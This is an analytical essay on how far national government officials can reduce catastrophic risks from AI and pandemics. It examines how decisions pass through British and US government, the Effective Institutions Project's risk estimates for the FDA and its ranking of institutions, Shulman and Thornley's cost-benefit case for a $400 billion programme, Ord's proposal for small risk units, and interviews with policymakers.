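# How much national government officials can reduce catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics

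## The question and who holds which powers

Pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could both do severe harm to a large part of humanity. A pandemic can begin in nature, through an accident in a biology laboratory, or with a deliberately engineered pathogen. Advanced AI could cause such harm if people misuse very capable systems, for instance to build weapons, or lose control of them. Three kinds of institution can make these events rarer or less deadly. National governments make law, run health services and pay for research. International bodies are organisations created by states, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). AI companies, often called laboratories, develop the most capable AI systems.

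Suppose someone wants to use their money or career to lower the chance of an AI or pandemic catastrophe. How much depends on national governments and their officials, meaning elected politicians, political appointees, and career civil servants?

### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm to a large part of humanity. Authors set their own thresholds for "severe" and "large", and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, acknowledges that nobody has a crisp definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it at about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, provided humanity can eventually recover. That threshold counts people affected,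 and a pandemic affects far more people than it kills. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, in a part that Congress added in December 2022, gives no number and covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation "at the global scale". Its examples include severe pandemics and threats from emerging technologies, whether intended or accidental.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The US Congress defined it more narrowly in statute, as the risk of extinction only. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers much the same definition and rejects it, partly because humanity is bound to end some day. The choice of definition matters to the question of what governments can do. A worldwide tyranny that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be an existential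 catastrophe only under the broader definition, and a government may well be responsible for it.

### Important institutions and useful pounds

A lever is an institution, or a group of people in it, whose decisions can change the size of a risk. (Some writers use the word for the tools instead. In *Advanced AI Governance*, a long literature review, a licensing law is a lever and the legislature that passes it is a "key actor".) A lever's importance doesn't determine how much an extra person or extra money would achieve. The British Treasury is very important, but one more clever graduate working there, or one more pound spent on lobbying it, may change nothing. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person, the grant or the decision.

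An official's counterfactual effect is hard to estimate even in the best cases. *Policy-oriented government jobs*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retells a story from 1997. On the Sunday after Labour's election victory, Tony Blair rang Alan Milburn, told him that the party had no health policy, and gave him the job of finding one. Milburn met Graham Winyard, the deputy chief medical officer. Winyard says their meeting led to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which helps the health service decide which treatments work well enough to be worth their cost. But this is Winyard's own account, and Milburn needed ideas and might have picked up much the same one from somebody else a few months later. The conversation could have created the institution, brought it forward, or made almost no difference.

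80,000 Hours also divides the government's budget by the number of people who administer it. When it did this, before 2020, Britain was spending £802 billion a year and had about 5,100 senior civil servants (career officials near the top of a department), which comes to £157 million each. This is nearly useless as a measure of influence. Dividing the budget among Britain's hundred or so ministers instead gives £8 billion each, which counts the same money a second time. Much of it also goes on pensions, hospitals and debt interest, which no single official can redirect. 80,000 Hours' own, far more modest guess is that a talented civil servant might improve the way budgets are spent by 1 to 10 per cent, worth perhaps hundreds of thousands of pounds a year in an area that matters. It admits that this guess rests on rough impressions. Its advice to applicants is sounder. A recruit adds only what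 they do better than the person who would otherwise have got the job, and on a subject like pandemics a recruit who does worse can do real damage.

### How a decision passes through a government

In a hypothetical example, a British civil servant wants to sample sewage at airports and in the largest cities and sequence the genetic material in it, so that doctors learn of a new virus before hospitals fill up. The programme would cost £40 million a year and require a law obliging airports and water companies to let the samplers in.

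Somebody must first get the sewage proposal onto the agenda. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes how this happens: a minister asks for something, a problem works its way up through the department, or events force a decision. A civil servant can push the proposal upwards but can't make a minister care about it. People in a department can know about a problem for years before it reaches the agenda. *Ministers reflect on the civil service* (McAlary and Bryer, 2026) draws on the think tank's archive of nearly 200 interviews with ministers. One of them, Francis Maude, recalled complaining about waste in government procurement. A retired permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a department) told him that everyone had known about it for ages, and Maude wanted to know why nobody had done anything.

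Once a minister is interested, civil servants work up the options, and they have a great deal of discretion. They can propose covering three airports or thirty, and having a health agency or a university run the programme. They can also consider whether it needs a law or whether the airports would agree to it if asked. Jim Knight, a former minister, recommends that last kind of question in the Institute for Government's *Policy making* (2024), where the think tank also urges ministers to ask what assumptions underlie the analysis. Ministers should do so, because whoever chooses the assumed odds of a pandemic and the assumed weeks of warning also decides much of the answer.

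The advice then goes to the minister as a "submission", a paper that explains why a decision is needed, gives several options with their risks and benefits, and makes a recommendation. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union, complained of getting a long document topped by a two-page summary, then a one-page summary, then a private secretary's handwritten note. He thought this was a way of controlling what ministers knew. Jeremy Hunt, a former chancellor, found that his civil servants lacked the confidence to tell him when an idea was barmy.

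The politician makes the choice. Michael Fallon, defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, described telling his civil servants that he knew they recommended A and would next recommend B, but he was doing C, and they did C. Because the sewage programme also involves transport and the environment, the health minister needs colleagues' agreement, either in a cabinet committee, whose decisions bind every minister, or by writing to its members. Prime ministers sometimes settle such matters beforehand with one or two people. In Washington, the head of an agency would decide, or the president if agencies disagreed.

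Only Parliament, or Congress in the United States, can approve government spending, but legislators and ministers don't examine every line. One civil servant told 80,000 Hours that during a Treasury spending review she had determined how £250 million was spent, by persuading her seniors while ministers scrutinised only larger sums. This is one anonymous person's account of her own importance, so it deserves some scepticism, but the sum is at least six times the cost of the sewage programme.

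If the programme needs a law, only the legislature can pass it. In Britain civil servants prepare the bill, and much of its effect depends on details in the wording, such as whether an airport may refuse, who sees the data and how large the fine is. Acts often leave such details for ministers to set later by regulation, and civil servants draft the regulations too.

Once a minister has made a decision, the work returns to civil servants, who have discretion over how to implement it and can let it lapse. Kenneth Clarke, who served in several cabinets, found that a minister had to check within a month whether anybody had acted on a decision. Baroness Fairhead, a trade minister, remembered civil servants who said yes and then didn't do it. These are former ministers speaking on the record, some of them with grudges, and civil servants have their own complaints about ministers who give no clear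 direction. But decisions could plausibly lapse without any bad faith, because a sampling programme that finds nothing for five years is easy to underfund.

Civil servants have the most influence when developing options, advising ministers, drafting policy and carrying it out. 80,000 Hours adds that this influence depends on the minister caring enough for something to happen but not enough to manage the details. Only politicians can choose between the options and vote on funding and laws.

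### Politicians, appointees and civil servants

Few people in Britain's government are political appointees. *Central government and the civil service*, a guide from the Northern Bridge consortium of universities, explains that the prime minister picks about 100 members of Parliament to be ministers. Ministers bring in a few special advisers to do political work. Nearly everyone else, up to the permanent secretary, is a career civil servant who stays when the government changes. Because their careers don't depend on a minister's favour, civil servants can deliver bad news. In principle they also remember what the last government tried, but they change posts so often that David Lidington, as justice secretary, found a minister supplying the memory that the department should have had. Even permanent secretaries can be sacked. McAlary and Bryer count the recent sacking of Sir Olly Robbins, permanent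 secretary at the Foreign Office, among the events that have soured relations.

An American president chooses who fills several thousand government posts. These include the department secretaries and the under secretaries and assistant secretaries below them, whose jobs would mostly go to career staff in the British government. The 2022 law gives an idea of how far down these appointments go. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with "senior designees" of many officials, including the president's national security adviser, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, and the health department's Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. Most of the officials listed are presidential appointees, and most leave with their president. The report on the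 assessment is due every ten years, which is longer than two presidential terms.

The British and American systems offer different routes to influence. A British civil servant may, after fifteen or twenty years of promotions, advise ministers directly, under one party and then another. An American career official usually has at least one political appointee, and often several, between them and the decision. But a new president replaces the appointees all at once, and a professor or think-tank researcher can move directly into one of those jobs if they are ready at the right time and belong to the right party.

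### Who can do what

The inventory in *Advanced AI Governance* runs to dozens of tools, from export controls to bug bounties. Sorted by what they allow their holders to do, and with pandemics added, they come down to something like this:

| Power | National governments | International bodies | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | Yes, from taxes and borrowing | Yes, mostly from what states and donors give them | Yes, from revenue and investors |
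| Forbid | Yes, by law, within their own territory | Rarely, and only if states have agreed to it; the European Union, which makes binding law, is the exception | Only to their own staff, and to customers by contract |
| Inspect | Yes, where the law gives a right of entry or access | Only where a treaty provides for it | Their own systems; one another's by agreement |
| Buy | Yes, in bulk and in advance | Some, on behalf of member states | Yes, for their own needs |
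| Gather secret information | Yes, through intelligence agencies | Hardly; they depend on what states share | Only what they know of their own systems and users |
| Negotiate treaties | Yes | They host and draft; states sign | No, though they can lobby and make voluntary promises |
| Stop a project today | Sometimes, if an existing law allows it and no court objects | No | Yes, their own |

The first column slightly overstates governments' power, because no single person holds all the powers it lists. Legislatures pass bans and approve spending, the executive makes purchases, gathers intelligence and negotiates, and judges can overturn the decisions of both. These powers also depend on the country. British ministers can't close a project in California, even if Parliament wants them to. The last column is about AI. A biology laboratory can also halt its own experiments immediately, but once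 a pandemic is under way, there is little an AI company could halt that would help.

Such different institutions can be compared on three measures: reach (how much of the risk an action affects), speed (how fast it takes effect) and durability (how long the effect lasts). The sewage programme would have a middling reach, since it would detect a virus that arrives in Britain but not one spreading unnoticed elsewhere. It would be slow to start if it had to wait for a law. The legal duty would last until Parliament repealed it, but the money might last only until the next spending review. A laboratory's board can pause a piece of research within hours, but the pause covers only one company, and the board can reverse it the next week. A treaty takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that sign it, but its rules may outlive everyone who drafted them.

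Responsiveness, the remaining test, is how far outside effort can change what the lever does. It multiplies the others: if a minister could halve the risk of a pandemic but nobody could persuade him of anything, a funder would achieve nothing by trying to influence him. Responsiveness is also the hardest of the four to observe. Simon James, in a chapter on British ministers and their civil servants, notes that outsiders can see much of what goes into a decision, such as lobbying, statistics and pressure in Parliament, and much of what comes out. Lobbyists call the stage in between, when the minister and civil servants settle the matter, the "black box". Outsiders therefore struggle to tell whether an adviser changed a minister's mind or told him what he had already decided.

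## Calculations of how much risk a government decision can affect

Outsiders who don't know how a government makes its decisions can still estimate how much risk they could affect by influencing them. They usually break the question into parts, guess a number for each part and multiply the numbers. Some start with the size of the risk, and others start with the size of the budget.

### Multiplying four guesses

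The Effective Institutions Project, a group that looks for ways to improve decisions in powerful organisations, published a method of the first kind in 2021. Its simpler version is for an institution that nobody yet has a detailed plan to reform. For a single risk it comes to this:

*reduction in risk = R × s × m × (1 − a)*

R is the probability of the catastrophe over the next hundred years, and s is the share of that probability which the institution could reasonably influence. The fraction of that share which a large, well-designed effort to improve the institution's decisions could remove is m. Other reformers would achieve some fraction, a, of this reduction anyway, so the newcomer can take credit for the remaining 1 − a. With several risks, one adds up R × s for all of them and multiplies the total by m × (1 − a).

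In the terms used to compare levers, R × s is the institution's reach, m is close to its responsiveness, and 1 − a turns the result into a counterfactual effect. Speed and durability have no separate terms. This omission is odd in a calculation covering a century, since a reform of a government agency is unlikely to last even twenty years.

The Project also has a fuller version of the calculation for people who have a plan. They must estimate how long the reform would last, how much their involvement would raise its chance of happening, what harm the attempt might do, and what it would cost. Dividing the benefit by the cost lets funders compare grants.

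### The Food and Drug Administration as a worked example

The Project applied the simpler version to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and vaccines and oversees food safety. The agency had just played a large part in getting Covid-19 vaccines to Americans, and critics accused it of several missteps in that work. The Project wanted to estimate how valuable it might be to better prepare the FDA to make urgent decisions with little information, for instance through an agency-wide emergency protocol.

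The Project drew on the researcher Michael Aird's database of published existential risk estimates for the probabilities. A repeat of Covid-19 wouldn't be severe enough to count. The shares in the third column are the Project's own guesses.

| Existential risk | Probability over a century | Share the FDA could influence | Product, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 0.0002% to 3% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.0000002 to 0.15 |
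| Collapse of the food supply | 0.005% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.0000005 to 0.005 |
| All others | 1% to 16% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.00001 to 0.016 |

For pandemics, the FDA could influence at most 5 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, which is 0.15 percentage points. The Project assumed that deliberate effort could remove 60 per cent of this, because the public wants the agency to decide well and fairly simple measures such as scenario planning might help a lot. It expected other reformers to achieve about half of the improvement anyway. The upper bound for pandemics is therefore 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.045 points. The highest values in all three rows add up to 0.171 points, and multiplying by the same two factors gives 0.051. The Project reports a ceiling of about 0.05 points over the century, or 1 chance in 2,000.

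That would be an enormous effect for one agency in one country, and the Project doesn't think it likely. It says the chance that the FDA's actions decide humanity's future is more plausibly about 1 in 10,000 than 0.171 points, and it puts the likely benefit of engaging with the agency at 0.0001 to 0.001 points. These figures are inconsistent. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01 points, and 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.003 points, three times the top of the stated range. A benefit within that range would require a chance between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 30,000. The midpoint of the table's overall range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 75,000. That would give a benefit of 0.0004 points, which is within the stated range, so perhaps the 1 in 10,000 is a mistake. The Project doesn't show its calculation.

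The guess about the FDA's share matters more than this slip. The Project chose 0.1 to 5 per cent because the agency greatly affected the course of Covid-19 in one of the world's largest countries. This suggests that the share is above zero, but it isn't evidence for 5 per cent over 0.5. A disease capable of ending humanity would also differ from Covid-19 in ways that affect how much the FDA matters. It might kill too fast for any approval to help, or be so frightening that regulators would approve a vaccine whatever their emergency protocol said.

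### Ranking the world's institutions

In 2022 the Effective Institutions Project applied its method more widely, to find out which institutions were most worth trying to improve. It compiled a list of 1,207 organisations, looked at who had sat on 55 global commissions, and wrote to 92 experts, including scholars, retired diplomats, heads of foundations and journalists. Thirty replied. The American presidency or executive branch, Congress, the Chinese Communist Party or government, and Meta (the owner of Facebook) were each nominated by more than a third of them. The Project narrowed the candidates to 77, wrote profiles of 41 and estimated what $100 million of well-planned spending might achieve at each.

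It ranked the 41 organizations twice, once by their effects on people's wellbeing over ten years and once by their effects on existential risk over a hundred years. Each top ten had five companies, four national bodies and one international body. Each cell below is in alphabetical order.

| | Wellbeing over 10 years | Existential risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, DeepMind, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Alphabet (owner of Google and DeepMind), Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
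| National bodies | China's State Council, Executive Office of the US President, Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, US National Security Council | Executive Office of the US President, Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, US Congress, US National Security Council |
| International bodies | World Health Organization | European Union |

The Project took the total existential risk this century to be about 8 per cent. It estimated that good efforts at all 41 institutions might reduce that by up to 1.2 percentage points, with the top ten institutions accounting for over 70 per cent of the reduction. It asked readers not to take the numbers literally, because the work had taken only 250 to 300 hours. The writers based 24 of the 41 profiles on desk research alone, and none of the profiles was reviewed by several outside experts.

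The second list ranks anything close to the development of AI higher, regardless of its other merits, because the estimates of AI risk in Aird's database are generally much higher than those for other risks. The list is therefore not evidence that companies matter more than governments. The WHO drops off it because the database has low figures for existential risk from pandemics. The Project concedes that if the database has too many researchers who are unusually pessimistic about AI, its ranking is biased in the same way. The first list, which includes the WHO, is more relevant to somebody who worries more about a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people than about one that permanently ends civilisation.

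The way institutions were chosen also weakens the finding that opportunities cluster in a few of them. The 70 per cent figure covers only the 41 institutions in the calculation, most of which were included because someone thought them powerful. The survey asked experts which institutions were most powerful or influential, not which would change under pressure. Spending $100 million to influence a small treaty secretariat might achieve far more than spending it to influence the White House, but the method could not show this unless the secretariat was on the list.

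An exchange under the Effective Institutions Project's report clarifies a little how the team judged responsiveness. A critic doubted that the institutions it favoured were open to influence. Ian David Moss, who led the work, replied that the team had assumed that larger, more bureaucratic organisations were harder to influence unless it had evidence otherwise. He added that he had seven LinkedIn connections in common with the president's chief of staff. This does illustrate how small Washington is, but shared acquaintances are little evidence that he could change the chief of staff's mind.

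Parts of the ranking are out of date. OpenAI then had about 250 employees, and the Project counted its small size and altruistic origins as reasons to expect it to take advice. Anthropic, now one of the leading laboratories, appears only as a new organisation founded by some former OpenAI safety researchers. Google scored lower on existential risk because its in-house AI division wasn't openly trying to build AI as capable as a human, but in 2023 Google merged that division with DeepMind. The European Union's law on AI was still a draft. The presidency and the National Security Council did well partly because their priorities and structure can change so easily, so their scores may hold only until the next election. The Project itself has moved in the direction its second list suggests. In a message published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, the Project says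 that most of its resources now go into the governance of AI.

### What a government would get for $400 billion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask instead whether reducing these risks would be good value for the American government by its usual standards. American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and pollution rules. They put a dollar value on the deaths a rule would prevent and compare it with what the rule costs.

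Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than most authors set for a global catastrophe. They take their probabilities for the next century mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is 1.85 per cent per decade. Since such an event would kill at least five people in every nine, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying on the roads.

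They then put together a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer biology laboratories, arms-control measures and research on making AI safe. The two largest items are $176 billion to fund the pandemic defences in President Biden's 2023 budget request for a full decade, and $122 billion for a national network that would look for unusual genetic material in rivers and sewage, similar to the British sewage programme but much larger. Work on nuclear risk and AI would receive up to $10 billion each. The total is $320 billion, and they allow for $400 billion.

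Shulman and Thornley suppose that the programme would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, but they don't derive this figure. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley value these lives using the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death. This is the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and it makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion. Because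 agencies value future benefits less than present ones, Shulman and Thornley discount this total by 7 per cent a year for ten years. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion.

The programme would cover its costs if it cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values almost throughout. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

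The calculation is based on what Americans will pay to avoid their own deaths, not on the value of people in the distant future. Longtermists, who give great weight to how the long-run future goes, often argue that extinction would be so bad because it would prevent vast numbers of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government can't base its policy on this argument, because many voters don't accept that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. The argument would also justify crushing burdens on the living for tiny reductions in risk, such as isolating whole colonies of people underground so that they could one day rebuild civilisation. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if it counts no one else, including foreigners.

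The programme's spending is poorly matched to the risks it targets. About 94 per cent of the itemised cost is for biology, while AI, the source of more than half the assumed risk, gets 3 per cent. Ord's figure implies about a 0.3 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic of this size within a decade. The biological programmes would have to eliminate a third of that risk to achieve the 0.1 percentage point reduction by themselves, which may be possible. But the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley prefer is larger than the entire pandemic risk on Ord's figure. For it to be right, either pandemics must be considerably more dangerous than Ord's figure implies, or the $20 billion for AI and nuclear war must reduce risk by a large amount. Shulman and Thornley do think Ord's figure is too low for their purpose, because it covers only existential catastrophes.

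One of their footnotes makes a stronger argument. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, compared with a cost of about $30 billion a year for the pandemic part of the programme. The margin is thin and one pandemic a century is a small sample, but the argument is based on a past event and doesn't require guessing the odds of five billion deaths.

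These calculations support government spending on the programme, but they are little help in estimating what any one official can achieve, since Congress would have to vote for the money. If a civil servant's memo raised the chance of Congress funding the whole programme by 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit would be about 180 American lives saved, based on Shulman and Thornley's figures. But nobody knows how to distinguish such a memo from one that had no effect.

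### Dividing the budget among officials

A British civil servant has estimated how much government spending an individual official can influence. The government spent around £850 billion in 2018–19. The civil servant assumed that politics and existing commitments fix 99 per cent of this, and divided the remaining £8.5 billion among the roughly 25,000 officials who work on policy. The result is £340,000 each, which is much more sensible than the figure 80,000 Hours got by dividing the whole budget among senior civil servants.

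The same civil servant estimated that each of about 200 Treasury officials who oversee spending covers £3.4 billion of the budget, of which 1 per cent, or £34 million, is open to influence. The inputs actually give £4.25 billion and £42.5 million. The lower figures would fit a budget of £680 billion, so the civil servant may have left something out without saying so. An error of a fifth hardly matters, because the 1 per cent is itself a guess and could as easily be 0.1 or 5 per cent.

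The average is of little use to someone choosing a job, because the civil servant suspected that most of the influence lies in a few posts at the right moment. He or she guessed that only about 1 in 100 policy officials does more good than a person who gives £30,000 a year to very effective charities. Influencing how money is spent is also worth much less than the money itself. If an official moves £340,000 from a decent project to one that is 10% better, the public gains £34,000. Little of that gain will relate to pandemics or AI unless the official works on them.

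### What a few dozen risk officials would cost

In *Three lines of defence*, Ord estimated the cost of particular government posts. He wrote it as evidence for a parliamentary inquiry, shortly before the British government published its 2021 review of security and foreign policy. He complained that nobody in government was responsible for making sure that departments' plans for extreme risks were adequate. In the National Risk Register, its public list of dangers, the government had said that emerging infectious diseases might cause up to 100 deaths.

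Ord proposed eight small units inside government departments, each with two to six civil servants, for a total of 24. They would cost £2.08 million a year, including pensions and office space. Three people in the business department would follow progress in AI and bring technical experts into government, for £260,000. Six in the health department would work on biological security, for instance by pushing for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, for £514,000. The other units would deal with extreme climate change, defence, the electricity grid, research, risk management and international work.

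A new deputy national security adviser with ten staff would hold the departments to account, at a cost of just under £1 million. An independent institute of 13 people would audit the whole system for about the same amount. Ord added £4.14 million a year for initial projects, which brought the total to £8.26 million. He also reported that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about twenty experts were interested in the jobs.

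A minister could quickly accept or reject this proposal, but not a $400 billion programme. Ord says that better management of extreme risks has an expected value of millions of lives, but he doesn't estimate how much risk his 48 people would remove.

The plan costs about £83 million over ten years. Suppose that a catastrophe of the size Shulman and Thornley have in mind would kill 37 million people in Britain, and that Britain values a statistical life at £2 million. Without discounting, the plan would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 900,000. It might well do that, but so might almost any cheap office with a sensible remit, and nobody could distinguish a unit that achieves a reduction this small from one that achieves nothing. When the stakes are this high, nearly every proposal passes this test, so the calculation can't help a minister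 choose between Ord's biological security unit and somebody else's.

### How far to trust the results

Multiplying uncertain inputs compounds their uncertainty. In the FDA example, the highest estimate of pandemic risk is 15,000 times the lowest, and the highest guess at the agency's share is 50 times the lowest, so the highest product is 750,000 times the lowest. This range leaves out any uncertainty about the 60 per cent and the half, for which the Effective Institutions Project gives single numbers. Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. The Project therefore recommends using computer simulation to draw thousands of random values from each range and see where most of the products fall, but it did not do this for the FDA example.

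Even for a concrete plan, the range of estimates can be wide. The Project's other example is a campaign in Zürich, where a charity launched a ballot initiative and in 2019 voters roughly doubled the city's budget for foreign aid. The Project knew the campaign's cost and the size of the new budget, yet it estimated the benefit at between 40 and 10,000 units of wellbeing per $100,000 spent, a 250-fold range. The equivalent range for anti-malaria charities was 1,500 to 8,500. The benefit of preventing extinction is even harder to estimate, because researchers can't measure the results as they can for overseas aid.

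The calculations also rely on some of the same guesses. Ord's probabilities appear in his own proposal and in Shulman and Thornley, and the 3 per cent at the top of the FDA's pandemic range matches his figure. If he is wrong by a factor of ten, all three calculations are wrong, so they don't independently confirm that governments should do more.

For a funder or job-seeker, the main problem with the FDA figure is that it's an upper limit on what a large, well-designed effort might achieve. It also leaves out any harm a clumsy attempt could do, which the Project considers only in the version with a specific plan. One extra recruit or grant would achieve an unknown share of that limit. Dividing the limit by the number of reformers would be wrong for both the first reformer, who might find an easy and important improvement, and the tenth, who might find nothing left to do.

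The Effective Institutions Project gives two reasons for using numbers. The first is that forecasting experiments suggest careful, well-calibrated estimates can beat intuition even when uncertainty is high. This is only partly reassuring, because forecasters learn calibration by finding out whether they were right, and nobody will ever find out the FDA's true share of existential risk. The second reason is better. Without numbers, people would still decide which institutions matter, but on even vaguer impressions. Numbers also let readers check the reasoning. For instance, anyone who multiplies 0.01 by 0.3 in the Project's example can see that it contains a mistake.

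## What officials say about their own influence

The Effective Institutions Project had to guess how much institutions would change under pressure. People who work in them have seen attempts to change them succeed and fail, so their testimony might improve on that guess. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) asked policymakers how well the world handles global catastrophic risks and what makes it hard to do better.

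### Sixteen interviews

Nathan and Hyams, of the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people with jobs in AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. The others worked for companies or civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams began with contacts they trusted and organisations they approached directly, then asked interviewees to suggest others. This method reached some very senior people who might have ignored a stranger's questionnaire, but it also favoured people who knew one another and were willing to talk about catastrophes for up to 80 minutes. They don't claim that their findings hold for policymakers in general.

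The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020. They covered each person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, the quality of present arrangements, the obstacles to better ones, and the role of the public. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels and built themes from the groups. They put passages about disasters prompting reform under "reactiveness", for example, and put "reactiveness" under "scepticism". This method suits an exploratory study, but it can't show how common a view is, and other researchers might have drawn different themes from the same interviews.

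### Little faith in the system

Interviewees in both AI and biology were sceptical of present arrangements. In early 2020 a health security specialist at the United Nations said that if a crisis came tomorrow it would be too late. Someone who wrote AI policy wasn't sure how the world would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. In late 2019 an epidemiologist who had advised governments recalled that the United States changed its thinking about threats only after September 11th, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. This warning is better evidence than most expert pessimism because it came before Covid-19.

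Nathan and Hyams call their second theme realism, meaning awareness of how states' interests limit what anyone can do. The health security specialist expected a country producing something in a crisis to supply its own citizens first, whatever agreements it had signed. The epidemiologist said that bodies such as Public Health England struggle to get steady funding because governments regard emergencies as unpredictable and outside normal business. An official with long experience of international bodies said that their staff respond to the news cycle, to agencies competing for the same budget, and to the mandates states give them.

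But interviewees didn't think these forces determined everything. One, who had left a government research job for civil society, compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. Whether this is right matters a great deal to a funder. Somebody who brings lawmakers a finished proposal might get it through if they are merely busy, but briefing them will achieve little if they neglect pandemics because voters don't reward preparation.

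Officials working on specific problems also tended to distrust grand new designs, and they quickly turned the conversation to what they could achieve soon by extending existing practice. This habit is useful, but it may make it easier to set aside the most serious risks, which have no obvious next step.

### More faith in themselves

The same interviewees were surprisingly confident about what one person could do. The official with experience of international bodies thought that small conversations with people who would later advise governments or manage sovereign wealth funds might be "the most influential thing that I will have done". The official added, "But I'll never know", and the same uncertainty applies to all such testimony.

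Much of this confidence concerned the choice of words. The health security specialist explained that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", treasury officials want to know what that means and what return they will get, and there is no standard definition. Interviewees disagreed about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One said that it scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would sound more familiar. Another hoped that in three to five years they could say "global catastrophic risk" to a four-star general without being taken for a doomsday prepper. Congress wrote the phrase into law in December 2022, so the interviews may already be out of date on this point.

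The best story of individual influence comes from an interviewee who works to persuade American legislators. He convinced a senior aide to a member of Congress that one kind of catastrophic risk deserved more attention, though he said the member didn't really care about or understand the subject. He then helped the aide slightly change the wording of a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to research on the ethics of that risk.

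The story is plausible. As with the anonymous Treasury official's £250 million, money moved because nobody more senior was watching closely. But the man telling it is describing his own success, and Nathan and Hyams give neither the sum nor the name of the directive. Another lobbyist might have secured the money a year later. Even if the change in wording was entirely his doing, its effect on the risk depends on what the ethics research achieved, which the story doesn't cover.

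Interviewees thought such openings were widest early on. The official with international experience said that one can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised". Before then, few people have a settled view or a constituency to please, and whoever supplies the first definitions influences what people later argue about. A policy that acquires money and staff at this stage also becomes harder to dislodge, because people go on working on whatever is in front of them. The health security specialist gave this as one reason why the International Health Regulations, the rules on how states deal with outbreaks, have survived, even though one might not expect short-sighted states to accept them.

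This is plausible, but Nathan and Hyams quote only five or six people on individual influence. All of them have reason to think their work matters, since people who decide it doesn't are likely to leave.

### Three levels of obstacles and opportunities

Nathan and Hyams sort what they heard into three levels taken from a study of climate policy. The individual level covers people and how they deal with one another, the institutional level covers organisations, and the societal level covers culture, economics and competition between states.

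| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | No new ones | Individual action; helping non-governmental organisations |
| Institutional | Short-term incentives; policy language; momentum of existing policy; neglect of the topic | Policy language; momentum for reform; possibly new institutions |
| Societal | Economic competition; strategic competition | None listed |

The cell at the bottom right is empty because of how the levels are defined, so it is less discouraging than it looks. Nathan and Hyams reason that any change must be started by an individual or an institution, so they count it at one of those levels. Yet a disaster that frightened voters into demanding tougher laws would surely be an opportunity at the level of society. Nathan and Hyams accept that overcoming military and economic competition would probably take broad support from politicians or electorates.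 Talk of global catastrophe might help build that support, even if it puts off officials in a meeting.

Psychologists have described many biases that lead people to misjudge unlikely disasters, and Nathan and Hyams discuss them in their introduction. But the policymakers they interviewed suggested no new individual-level obstacles. They blamed incentives, overwork and rivalry between states, and hardly mentioned that policymakers like themselves might be wrong.

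They also did not suggest, unprompted, reforms such as commissioners for future generations, who would make legislators consider people not yet born. The fourth theme is that their hopes lay largely outside government. A biotechnology expert wanted new bodies to connect scientists with regulators. The head of a non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for working on safety policy, which brings them neither profit nor tenure. Another director pointed out that safeguards in one country may encourage businesses to move to another. A voluntary code that only some companies adopt could have the same problem. All the interviews took place at least two years before ChatGPT appeared, so any hopes they had for AI companies concerned a much smaller industry under less commercial pressure.

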